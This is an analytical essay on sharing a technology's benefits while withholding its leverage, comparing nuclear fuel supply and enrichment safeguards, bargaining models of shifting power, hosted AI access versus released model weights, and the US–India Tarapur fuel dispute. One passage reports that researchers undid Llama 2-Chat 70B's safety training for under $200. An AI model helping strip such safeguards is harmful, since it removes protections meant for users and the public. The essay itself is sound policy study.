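# Sharing the benefits of a technology without transferring the leverage it confers

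## What is shared and what is kept back

A country can get the same electricity from nuclear power stations whether it buys reactor fuel abroad or owns a uranium enrichment plant. But the machines that make reactor fuel can also make the explosive material for a bomb, so a country that owns a plant can move towards a weapon with equipment it already has. Its neighbours must take this into account even if it never does so. Since the 1950s, the countries that hold nuclear technology have often tried to provide others with the electricity while keeping back the enrichment plants. Owners of rockets, satellites and artificial intelligence (AI) systems have made similar attempts.

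The *benefit* of a technology is what it gives its user in ordinary use, such as electricity, communications or answers from an AI model. *Leverage* is the ability it gives its holder to coerce others or demand better terms from them. When a *supplier*, the party that holds the technology, shares the benefit with a *recipient* but tries to keep the leverage, both sides take a risk. The recipient risks a *cut-off*, in which the supplier stops or suspends supply for any reason. The supplier risks *conversion*, in which the recipient turns the shared goods, services or know-how into a capability that the supplier meant to keep back.

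A recipient that fears a cut-off can also build its own source of the benefit, or *own supply*. Its motive may be innocent, since a country whose fuel deliveries have stopped has an ordinary commercial reason to want a fuel plant. But own supply of reactor fuel means an enrichment plant, so an unreliable supplier can lead a recipient to build the kind of plant the supplier wanted to prevent.

### Four forms of separation

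Suppliers have found four main ways to hand over a benefit and hold something back.

- A guaranteed stock. A supplier or an international body sets fuel aside, and a recipient may draw on it if its usual source fails. The recipient gets material but not the plant that makes it.
- A supply under inspection. The recipient holds the fuel, and often the reactor too, but gives up the freedom to use them unobserved.
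- A service in place of a design. The supplier launches the satellite, enriches the uranium or runs the AI model itself and delivers the result, keeping both the machine and the knowledge of how to build one.
- Sealed technology, often called "black box" equipment. The recipient may own or use the equipment but may not open, study or copy it, and so cannot build another.

Sealing a technology protects against copying but not misuse. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), the common export rules of a group of governments that sell nuclear goods, allow members to transfer established enrichment technology only "under conditions that do not permit or enable replication of the facilities". This guards against a second plant, but the plant already delivered still enriches uranium and could be misused. The guidelines address that risk through a legally binding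 promise not to enrich above 20 per cent, a design that makes higher enrichment as hard as practicable, and inspection.

### Uranium, plutonium and the time to a bomb

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, and most reactors need a higher concentration of that isotope. *Enrichment* raises the concentration, usually by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in fast centrifuges. Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 is *low-enriched uranium* (LEU), and anything above that is *high-enriched uranium* (HEU). Fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons typically use about 90 per cent.

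Those percentages make reactor fuel look much further from a weapon than it is. In natural uranium, seven of every thousand atoms are uranium-235. To reach 4 per cent enrichment, a plant removes 825 of the other atoms, leaving the seven in a total of 175. To reach 90 per cent, it has to remove only about 167 more. This count ignores the uranium-235 that every plant loses in its waste. It still shows why a stock of reactor fuel is a long head start for anyone with centrifuges, though a country without them can use it only as fuel.

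Plutonium is the other route to a weapon, and it complicates the contrast between buying fuel and owning an enrichment plant. Inside a working reactor, some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste products, until someone separates it chemically, a step called reprocessing. A country that buys all its fuel therefore still accumulates plutonium, though it needs a reprocessing plant to extract it.

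The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, publishes a glossary of safeguards terms. For each nuclear material, the glossary lists the amount at which the agency cannot rule out that a bomb could be made, and the time a state would need to turn that material into metal parts for a bomb.

| Material | Amount | Time to metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 8 kg plutonium, or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
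| Pure compounds of plutonium or HEU, such as oxides | the same | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or HEU in used fuel | the same | 1–3 months |
| LEU or natural uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The times assume that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested its processes and has built the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. A state without an enrichment plant cannot begin converting LEU. The table also gives a shorter time for spent fuel than for the fresh fuel that went into the reactor, which is the reason for *fuel leasing*, in which the supplier provides fuel on condition that the spent fuel is returned.

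*Safeguards* are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A comprehensive agreement covers all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. An item-specific agreement covers only listed materials, equipment or sites, so the country may lawfully run other plants without inspection. Under either type of agreement, inspectors can detect and report a diversion, but they cannot physically stop a government from diverting material. The IAEA uses estimates like those in the table to time its checks.

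How much warning would an alarm give? The usual measure is *breakout time*, the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It depends on the country's enrichment capacity and on the size and enrichment of the stock it starts from. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, shows how far the figure can move. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, which limited Iran's centrifuges and capped its stock at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 per cent, Iran would have needed at least a year. By March 2022, with more centrifuges and a larger, richer stock, the US estimate was as little as one week. (Airstrikes since June 2025 have left the state of the programme unclear.)

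Breakout time covers only producing the material for a weapon. In April 2022 a US official estimated that the remaining work on a weapon would take about another year. The measure also assumes that the country uses its declared plants, although the US government has judged secret ones the likelier route for Iran. Know-how shortens breakout time permanently, because engineers keep what they have learned even if the country ships out its uranium and dismantles its machines. According to the Congressional Research Service, US officials expected that returning to the 2015 limits would no longer restore the full year of breakout time, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges.

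### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Supplying nuclear technology in return for inspection goes back to Atoms for Peace, which US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1953. The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* made this a general rule. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise not to pass on nuclear weapons or help others make them (Article I). All other parties promise not to acquire them (Article II) and accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities (Article III). No party may export nuclear material, or specialised equipment for making it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material. Every party also undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament (Article VI).

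Article IV, which covers benefits, protects all parties' "inalienable right" to "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination", provided they respect Articles I and II. Its second paragraph commits the parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses, with consideration for the needs of developing regions.

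The article does not mention enrichment, so it leaves open whether countries have a right to enrich. In the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), an expert group appointed by the agency's director general in 2004 concluded that no legal barrier prevents a party in good standing from carrying out every stage of the fuel cycle on its own soil. The group thought a binding rule against national plants would change the treaty's bargain, and that countries without nuclear weapons would probably want further disarmament in exchange. It also recorded those countries' complaint that suppliers had already backed away from the promise of fullest exchange by restricting what they sell. Suppliers can answer that a duty to facilitate the "fullest possible" exchange is not a duty to sell any particular machine. That is a fair reading, but it only justifies refusing to sell,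 not objecting when a recipient builds its own plant under safeguards. Keeping the plant back therefore depends mostly on recipients agreeing to go without one.

That agreement can also end, because Article X allows a party to leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Even for a jointly owned plant, the expert group listed the risk that the host could expel the foreign staff, end its safeguards agreement by withdrawing from the treaty, and run the plant alone.

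### Weights and hosted access

A developer trains an AI model by passing enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of simple connected units, while an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the output is wrong. The resulting strengths, stored as numbers, are the model's *weights*. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote. Running the finished model to answer questions is a separate activity, and a developer can run many copies at once.

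Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it without asking the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who used less than $200 of computing to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model whose weights Meta had published. Weights resemble a uranium enrichment plant more than the fuel it makes, because the holder can keep producing the benefit and change what is produced. But weights alone do not enable the holder to train the next model, which takes chips, data and skilled people.

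The alternative is *hosted access*, in which the model stays on the supplier's computers. Users send requests to it over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes this as controlled interaction at arm's length. It says the developer has to restrict how people use the system and prevent them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Hosting helps with both because users never have a copy of the model to modify.

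A reactor uses up its fuel, so the recipient has to come back for more and the supplier can attach conditions to each delivery. Model weights are a computer file, which survives every use and costs almost nothing to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists trained models among the intangible goods that are easy to share and hard to control, and contrasts them with AI chips, which are physical objects that a seller can withhold. If the supplier cuts off access, a country with reactors can run them until the fuel is spent, while a user of a hosted model can lose it at once. Someone who has downloaded the weights keeps them, because the developer has no way to recall them.

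Even when a supplier hosts a general-purpose model rather than handing it over, the model's answers may include working attack code or help with a pathogen. The supplier therefore has to separate benefit from leverage request by request. This problem has no close nuclear counterpart, because electricity is not a weapon. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered an international body that would give many countries access to advanced AI, with the IAEA's fuel reserve as one of its precedents. They doubted that such a body could spread the benefits without spreading dangerous capabilities too.

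Keeping a model closed may also give the supplier less leverage than it seems to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best downloadable models only several months behind the leading closed ones. A recipient with its own chips can use a downloadable model if it is refused a closed one, whereas a recipient refused an enrichment plant has no comparable free substitute.

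### Does the supply last, and does it stay unconverted?

The two questions to ask of any such arrangement are what it shares and what it keeps back. They come almost directly from the IAEA expert group, which judged every proposal for the nuclear fuel cycle by "Assurance of supply and services" and "Assurance of non-proliferation", and found few ways in the historical record to satisfy both at once.

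A recipient has to consider the supplier's future policy as well as the current supply contract. The Nuclear Suppliers Group supports suspending sensitive exports to states that violate their safeguards obligations, and a recipient can avoid that by complying. But the group's members also reserve the right to add further conditions as a matter of national policy. Complying with existing conditions doesn't protect a recipient against new ones, but having several suppliers does. The expert group mentioned a power plant in Finland that in two years had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. When a recipient depends on a single supplier, that dependence gives the supplier leverage. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, note that leading AI states might use such dependence to influence recipients,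 and that some of those states may count this as a reason to share.

A cut-off counts as a failure of supply whatever its motive, because the recipient goes short even when the suspension is justified. Conversion has to cover knowledge as well as material, and it can be partial. A recipient that learns enough from a supplied plant to shorten its own programme by five years has achieved partial conversion, even if all the uranium is accounted for.

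The two aims also conflict. Storing several years' worth of fuel on the recipient's own soil protects it well against a cut-off, but also gives it more material to convert. Hosted access to an AI model keeps the weights from the recipient, but the access can be cut off at any moment.

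## When a concession changes the next negotiation

A state that gains a province also gains its taxes, its recruits and perhaps its high ground, so it can ask for more in the next negotiation. An enrichment plant similarly strengthens its owner's bargaining position. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), by the political scientist James Fearon, analyzes negotiations over things that are themselves sources of power.

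### Fearon's model

Two states, A and B, divide a territory in every period. A proposes a division in which it holds a share x, between 0 and 1, and B holds 1 − x. B then accepts the division or goes to war. A war ends the game, with the winner taking the whole territory for good and each side paying a one-off cost. A's chance of winning depends on the share it held in the *previous* period. If B fights at once, A has had no time to turn its new land into military strength, but by the next period it has. For a previous share of x, Fearon writes A's chance of winning as p(x), which never falls as x rises and runs from p(0) = 0 to p(1) = 1.

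Both sides know all of this, so nobody fights through miscalculation. A asks for as much as it can get without provoking a war, which means the share that leaves B indifferent between accepting and fighting. If A held x₀ last period and demands x₁ now, then x₁ solves Fearon's equation (2):

(1 − p(x₀)) / (1 − δ) − c = u(1 − x₁) + δ × [ (1 − p(x₁)) / (1 − δ) − c ]

The left side is the value to B of fighting now. B wins with probability 1 − p(x₀), which the old division determines. The discount factor δ is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, a territory that yields 1 every period forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 today. B's cost of war is c.

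The right side is the value to B of accepting. B enjoys its remaining share for one period, which is worth u(1 − x₁), and the bracket gives the value of its position in the next period. The bracket has the same form as the left side because A will again push B until it is indifferent between accepting and fighting, so B's future is worth what a war would be worth then. But the odds of winning that war depend on the new division. Conceding therefore reduces both what B enjoys now and its ability to resist later.

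### Fixed odds, and odds that follow the share

In this example, the discount factor is 0.9, the cost of war is 1 for each side, the initial division is even, and utility is linear, so a share of 0.4 is worth 0.4 per period.

Suppose first that each side's chance of winning a war stays at one half however the territory is divided. (This can hold only over a middle range of divisions, because Fearon assumes that a state with no territory is certain to lose.) Fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to B. Accepting A's demand of x₁ is worth (1 − x₁) + 0.9 × 4. The two are equal when B keeps 0.4, so A demands 0.6. B's reluctance to fight allows A this one gain, but the odds are the same in the next period, so A's best demand is still 0.6.

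Now suppose that p(x) = x, so that a state with 60 per cent of the territory has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Fighting is still worth 4 to B at the start. Accepting is worth (1 − x₁) + 0.9 × [10 × (1 − x₁) − 1], so A's best demand is only 0.51. A has to ask for less because each concession lowers B's chance of winning a later war. But the next period starts from 0.51, and the same calculation gives 0.52. At that rate B has nothing left after 50 periods, even though fighting was never better for B than accepting the next demand.

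Fearon also solves the cases in between, where the odds follow a straight line of slope b through the even division: p(x) = ½(1 − b) + bx. The slope measures how strongly a change in the share moves the odds. With the same numbers as before, his formulas give these results:

| Slope b | A's gain in the first period | A's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed odds) | 0.100 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.63 |
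| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.013 | 0.90 |
| 1 (odds equal the share) | 0.010 | 1.00 |

Separating benefit from leverage means trying to make p flat. A supplier that delivers reactor fuel but keeps the enrichment plant is trying to hand over some of x without changing p. The table suggests that partial success can be enough, since at a slope of 0.5 the concessions still end, with B holding 0.3 rather than 0.4. But the first column of results shows that the first demand gets smaller as the line gets steeper, even though the outcome for B gets worse. A supplier that considers each request separately, and finds each one small, therefore learns little about where the requests will end.

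These numbers give only weak support to an argument for separation. Discounted to the start, B's total is about 4 and A's is about 6, whether the odds are fixed or follow the share. When the odds follow the share, B holds more than 0.4 for the first nine periods and less than 0.4 after the tenth, and at a discount factor of 0.9 the early advantage makes up for B's eventual disappearance. So B, as modelled, has no reason to give up anything for a flat p. A real government might well have one, since few governments are indifferent to whether their state survives fifty periods on. A second reason appears once power can move in jumps.

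The territory in Fearon's model is fixed, so whatever A gains, B loses. A supplier of electricity or of answers from an AI model, by contrast, can share the benefit and have about as much left as before. That should make sharing easier than Fearon's model implies, but it does not change how sharing affects the odds in a later dispute.

### Why a jump in power can bring war

B will accept A's slices only if they are small, but some concessions cannot be divided into small ones. Fearon mentions strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, and gives the example of a river halfway between two capitals, where a state that crosses is certain to win.

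In a numerical version of the river example, the whole territory is worth 10, each side holds the half on its own bank, and war costs each side 1. A is somewhat better at fighting and would win with probability 0.65. War is therefore worth 0.65 × 10 − 1 = 5.5 to A, and keeping its half permanently is worth only 5, so A will not settle for what it has. War is worth 0.35 × 10 − 1 = 2.5 to B. If B concedes even a strip of its bank, it gets at most 0.5 this period and then faces an opponent that is certain to win and can take the rest, so B fights. The combined expected value of war is 8, although a lasting 60–40 split would have given A 6 and B 4. They cannot agree on that split because A cannot commit to stopping at 60 once it has crossed the river.

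This is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would prefer some agreement to war but at least one would have reason to break it later. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the same condition explains several kinds of war. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side gets what it could by fighting. In the river example, the surplus is 10 − 5.5 − 2.5 = 2. Crossing the river raises A's value for war from 5.5 to 9, or 8.1 after discounting, and this shift of 2.6 is larger than the surplus.

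In Fearon's version, sufficiently patient states can fight over a jump of any size, because a one-off loss from war becomes negligible beside an endless stream of benefits. Powell considers this an artefact. If war instead destroys a fraction d of the benefits for good, and the state that has to give ground also makes the offers, only a jump of at least d / (1 − d) is sure to bring war between patient states. When war destroys a fifth of the benefits, that threshold is 25 percentage points. If the dissatisfied state makes the offers, it takes the whole surplus, which leaves the other side no margin, and a small jump can still lead to war.

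For a supplier, a recipient's first enrichment plant matters more than another incremental concession, because the recipient could use it to further enrich the fuel from every earlier delivery, potentially to weapons grade.

### Bargaining over power itself

If the declining state fears a coming shift in power, the two sides could negotiate about the shift itself. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, builds a two-period model in which states can bargain over both territory and the military resources that decide wars. The rising state can give up some of those resources now, which makes its promise about the future credible because it will be too weak to profit from breaking it. In this model the states never fight, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been.

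States have made such bargains. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their navies, which involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux also counts the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951, which put French and German coal and steel production under a common authority that could monitor firms and impose fines. This let Germany's economy grow without France having to fear how Germany would use the steel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is another such bargain.

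The peaceful result assumes that benefit and leverage are already separate. In Chadefaux's first model, states enjoy only territory, and only other resources help them win wars. When Chadefaux lets territory supply both, war becomes possible again even without a jump, provided that p is steep enough and the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one. (Fearon had given both states the same discount factor.) Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, also cannot be acquired in parts. And a state that disarms to reassure one neighbour is weaker against all the others.

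A harder objection is that bargains over power require verification. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, find that peace holds when each side can see the other's military investments perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters those investments. When a state can hide an investment, it may hope to complete it before its rival can respond, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence of the investment.

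*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspecting a state for compliance often creates a security risk. Inspectors have to see enough to be confident that the state is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy decide where to strike. If no level of access is both revealing enough for one side and safe enough for the other, no deal is possible. The paper describes how Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, although it had no weapons programme to conceal, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Its account also explains why the Washington treaty worked when wider disarmament between the wars did not. Spies could verify the limits on large warships, so nobody had to admit inspectors.

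Civilian technology is probably one of the easier cases, since an inspector in a fuel plant learns less about a country's defences than one on a military base. But almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception*, and states that want to limit the military uses also want to keep the civilian ones. A ban on the whole technology would be simpler to check, but it would also remove the benefit the supplier had offered to share.

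### The supplier's promise

In Fearon's model, A keeps whatever B concedes until one side fights. Reactor fuel and hosted access to an AI model are different because the supplier must keep delivering them. The recipient therefore also needs a promise of continued supply, which Fearon's model does not cover.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how a strong state can make a promise of restraint believable. Its case is a US promise not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of its rivals, but much of the reasoning also applies to promises of supply. A government can *tie its hands* by ensuring that it will face a penalty if it breaks its word, for example by making the promise in public. Patell and Guest identify two weaknesses in this approach. A penalty that looks severe today may look trivial once the promising state has gained far more power. Governments also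 change, so even a sincere promise may not bind those in office when it has to be kept. The second weakness is serious for promises to supply reactor fuel, because a reactor can outlast many governments.

How reliable does a supplier have to be before a recipient will go without a plant of its own? The rule that follows is a simple illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the literature. Let q be the recipient's estimate of the chance of a cut-off in any one year, L the loss from a cut-off, and k the extra yearly cost of own supply compared with buying abroad, with construction spread over the life of the plant. Relying on the supplier costs the recipient qL a year on average. It builds when

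qL > k.

With L = 100 and k = 6, the threshold is a risk of 6 per cent a year, or about one cut-off every 17 years. A reserve that the recipient can draw on in an emergency, such as a bank of reactor fuel, lowers L. If it halves L to 50, the threshold rises to 12 per cent, and the recipient will tolerate a supplier twice as likely to cut it off.

The rule treats the recipient as a buyer with no interest in leverage. If a government values the military option from an enrichment plant at 6 or more a year, it will build the plant even if q is zero. Dependable supply can therefore dissuade a recipient from building only if its main worry is supply.

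The recipient's calculation also changes once the plant is built. Suppose that construction accounts for 4 of the 6 units of yearly cost and running the plant for the other 2. Before building, the recipient compares qL with 6. Afterwards, it compares qL with 2, because the construction money is already spent. A supplier that lets the risk rise above 6 per cent for a few years may therefore have to bring it below 2 per cent before the recipient has any commercial reason to close the plant.

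### What the supplier can demand

The cost of own supply also limits what a supplier can extract. If the risk of a cut-off is 2 per cent a year, relying on the supplier costs the recipient 2 a year in expected losses. The recipient will accept a higher price, or political conditions, worth up to another 4 a year before building its own supply becomes cheaper. In general the limit is k − qL, where k is the yearly cost of own supply, q is the yearly risk of a cut-off and L is the resulting loss, so it falls to zero at a risk of 6 per cent. A supplier can therefore demand more if it is dependable, but very little where k is low, as it is for a recipient that can run a downloadable AI model instead.

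That is the limit over the long run. But a recipient that has no plant and is threatened today stands to lose 100, and it would concede almost that much to keep its supply. A supplier that could collect 4 a year by behaving well can therefore collect far more with a single threat. However, a successful threat should raise the recipient's estimate of q, much as a real cut-off would.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model this problem for a dominant country that supplies others with financial services. The other countries first choose how far to support alternatives at home. The dominant country then makes its demands, which cannot leave a target worse off than losing access would. In the simplest version of the model, every country foresees the demands and cuts itself off completely in advance, and all of them end up worse off than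 they would be without coercion. The dominant country does better if it can commit beforehand to coerce less, because others then stay in its network. Clayton and colleagues also find that power rises steeply as a supplier approaches control of the whole market. A supplier that controls 95 per cent of an input has much more power than one that controls 85 per cent, because the extra 10 per cent available elsewhere gives a medium-sized economy an alternative. A recipient may therefore gain a good deal of safety from a modest second source.

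In that model, home-built alternatives are harmful mostly because they are wasteful, as countries give up the advantages of one large system. With uranium enrichment, the supplier fears the home-built alternative itself, so a supplier of nuclear fuel has a stronger reason than a supplier of payment systems to make its restraint believable.

### Control against reliability

The supplier also has a stronger reason to keep its power to stop deliveries, because a cut-off is its main punishment for conversion. Suppose that conversion would be worth 40 to a recipient and that the supplier would detect it half the time. If L, the recipient's loss from a cut-off, is 100, the expected penalty is 50, and the recipient does not convert the material. The reserve that made the recipient content to rely on imports halves that loss, so the expected penalty falls to 25, and the recipient now expects to gain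 more from conversion than it loses.

The supplier can fix this by closing the reserve to any recipient that converts, but then someone has to decide who has converted. If the supplier decides, it can make the accusation during an unrelated quarrel, so the recipient will value the reserve less. An independent body would protect the recipient better, but the supplier would have to accept that the body may be slow or may find the evidence insufficient.

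Even a recipient that complies can be cut off because of a change of government in the supplier country, a new law, or a trade dispute. The supplier can do this through the same export licence or server switch that it would use to punish conversion. Patell and Guest call a step that makes a promise difficult or impossible to break a *foreclosure guarantee*. A supplier could give one by delivering ten years of fuel in advance, but it would then have no fuel left to withhold if the recipient cheated.

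Conversion is also harder to detect than a cut-off. The recipient knows about a cut-off the day it happens, while the supplier may learn of conversion years later or never. The supplier therefore has a reason to act on suspicion, and an innocent recipient has a reason to expect that it might.

If the tension is as strong as this reasoning suggests, suppliers with tight control should have used it for purposes other than stopping conversion, and recipients with secure supply should have found conversion easier. It would be evidence against the reasoning if a supplier quarrelled with its recipient over other matters and kept delivering, even though it could have cut off deliveries.

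## Fuel under inspection: the Tarapur reactors in India

In 1963 the United States agreed to sell India all the fuel that two reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, would need over their expected working life. By 1981 American officials were telling India not to expect any more. The station kept running on fuel from other countries, but India lost a supplier that had promised to deliver until 1993, and the United States failed to get inspectors into the Indian plants that worried it most.

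### A promise for the life of the station

In hearings printed in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), James Ramey of the US Atomic Energy Commission called the Tarapur agreement the first under a policy of assuring foreign reactor operators of a long-term fuel supply. The agreement had a 30-year term because the commission allowed up to four and a half years for construction and 25 for operation. The US aid agency would lend India up to $80 million for the station, and General Electric made the reactors.

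The IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971) reprints the terms, under which the United States would sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed and India would use no other fuel there. Net sales could reach 14,500 kg of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent. India would own the fuel but could hold only enough to load the reactors fully, plus a working margin. This limited how much material India could convert and stopped it from building up a reserve in case supplies were cut off.

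India promised that nothing it received would be used for atomic weapons or "any other military purpose", and accepted inspection. But it put on record, "in contrast to the position of the United States", that it accepted safeguards on the reactors only because they would burn American fuel. If the fuel supply stopped, India could argue that there was no longer a reason to inspect the reactors.

### What the inspectors could check

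Safeguards at Tarapur began with bookkeeping. The station recorded every receipt, movement and loss of nuclear material, took stock at the end of each accounting period, and kept operating data that inspectors could use to calculate how much plutonium the reactors had made. It reported monthly, and reported any loss as soon as it was discovered. Inspectors could visit and take their own measurements. The material on site should equal the starting stock plus what the station received and produced, minus what it consumed and sent away.

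American officials held these inspection rights until the IAEA took them over in January 1971. The opening inventory listed 598 fuel elements containing about 83 tonnes of uranium, of which 1,865 kg was uranium-235. That is about 25 times the IAEA's 75 kg threshold for low-enriched uranium, but India could not enrich uranium at the time.

Inspection followed the material. If India moved Tarapur fuel to another plant, that plant came under safeguards while the fuel was there, but plants that never handled supplied material stayed outside these safeguards. India could withdraw material from the system by replacing it with an equal amount of the same type. Any of the three parties could end the 1971 safeguards agreement on six months' notice, although India's promises to the United States would have remained in force.

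The supplier's other control was over the reprocessing of spent fuel. Indian plants could reprocess Tarapur's fuel only "upon a joint determination of the Parties" that safeguards could work effectively there. Such consent rights matter because reprocessing makes inspection much harder. The plutonium in spent fuel is contained in metal assemblies, which inspectors can count, and the agreement forbade India to alter the assemblies before they reached a reprocessing plant. Once a plant has cut up and dissolved the assemblies, inspectors have to measure the plutonium in a liquid, with some error. In a plant that had handled 1,000 kg of plutonium, an error of 1 per cent would be 10 kg, more than enough for a bomb.

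In 1963 the Americans expected to consent to India reprocessing the Tarapur fuel. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told President Kennedy that India planned its own reprocessing plant and that the agreement would permit India to reprocess the fuel there under safeguards.

### The 1974 test and the 1978 Act

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that contained American heavy water. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking its promises to either supplier. India could have made the same argument about Tarapur, because the 1963 agreement defined an atomic weapon by the device's principal purpose. The United States therefore obtained a further commitment from India to use the American fuel only for the needs of the power station.

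The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed on 10 March 1978, made *full-scope safeguards* a condition of US nuclear exports to any country outside the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The buyer had to accept IAEA inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities, including plants it had built without help. India had accepted inspection only where foreign suppliers had required it. According to *U.S.-India safeguards dispute*, 12 of the 15 major nuclear facilities that India had running or under construction were outside IAEA safeguards, and the United States had supplied one of the 15.

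The new condition was a compromise. The Carter administration had opposed imposing it unilaterally because buyers might turn to other suppliers or build their own plants, according to a State Department legal memorandum printed in the U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980). Several leading members of Congress thought the condition would bring more countries under full inspection. The administration accepted it in return for a grace period and a provision for exceptions. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent body that licenses US nuclear exports, could not approve a shipment, the president could authorise it by executive order, and Congress then had 60 days in session to overturn the order.

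Deliveries were already late by then. In the 1978 Lok Sabha debate *Reported Decision of United States to Put off Release of Enriched Uranium*, Prime Minister Morarji Desai told the lower house of India's parliament that 7.6 tonnes due in September 1977 had still not left the United States. Tarapur imported 17 to 21 tonnes in an average year and had cut its output to save fuel. Three American environmental groups had asked the commission for public hearings on the export. ThePrint reports that Carter overruled the commission in April and released about eight tonnes.

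Desai told members that the supply was late but that the United States had not refused it, so India was still bound. If the Americans did refuse, he said, India would be free to buy elsewhere and to reprocess the used fuel. He acknowledged that the trouble had started with the 1974 explosion but did not think it justified the delay. He said that India could have had "a copious supply immediately" by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that he would rather close Tarapur than sign.

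That answer shows how little the United States could demand in return for the fuel. Tarapur was the only Indian power station that needed enriched uranium, because India had chosen a different reactor design for the others. Full inspection would have closed off India's option of making weapons, and an Indian government was never likely to give that up for two reactors with a combined output of 380 megawatts. A cut-off could do some harm to India's electricity supply, but threatening one could not secure what Congress was asking for.

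### One shipment, two votes

In September 1978 and August 1979, India's American agent applied for two more annual shipments. The Act required full-scope safeguards for applications filed after 10 September 1979, and also for earlier ones under which the first export "would occur" after 10 March 1980. Both applications met the first deadline, but the US government took so long to process them that neither shipment had left by the second.

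In May 1980 the commission decided that the full-scope rule therefore applied and declined to issue the licences. The State Department replied that Congress had added the second date only to stop exporters from filing early for fuel they did not yet need. Both Indian applications had proposed shipping before March 1980, and the US government had caused the delay. The commission's reading was simpler to apply, but it allowed the supplier to escape its obligation by delaying.

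*Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter, 1980) authorised the export of 39,718 kg of low-enriched uranium on 19 June. Carter treated the shipments as falling within the grace period, so that they would set no precedent. He also cited the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Iran, which had made good relations with India more valuable.

His main argument about proliferation concerned the fuel already in India. Refusing to ship more would let India claim that the United States had broken the agreement and that India was no longer bound by it. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, told the Senate that India might then reprocess the spent fuel, disregard the American veto over other uses of it, and withdraw it from IAEA safeguards, a step no country had ever taken with any material.

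This made the threat of a cut-off a weaker deterrent to conversion. Each delivery to Tarapur added to a stock of spent fuel, and India held that the controls on that stock depended on further deliveries. By 1980 the United States had supplied more than 200 tons of fuel, and it was shipping more partly to preserve the controls on what it had already supplied.

Henry Rowen, a professor of public management at Stanford, told the senators that this was blackmail, with the plutonium as a hostage. He argued that if India was free to do as it liked after 1993, as it maintained, continued supply would only postpone the problem and make it larger. He also doubted that the need was urgent and believed India had fuel for several years, but the State Department said the supply of fresh fuel had almost run out by August 1979.

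Congress could block the shipment only if both houses voted against it. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 against it on 18 September 1980. Six days later the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow it, after Carter had telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, according to press reports in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The vote preserved India's supply only for the two applications already filed.

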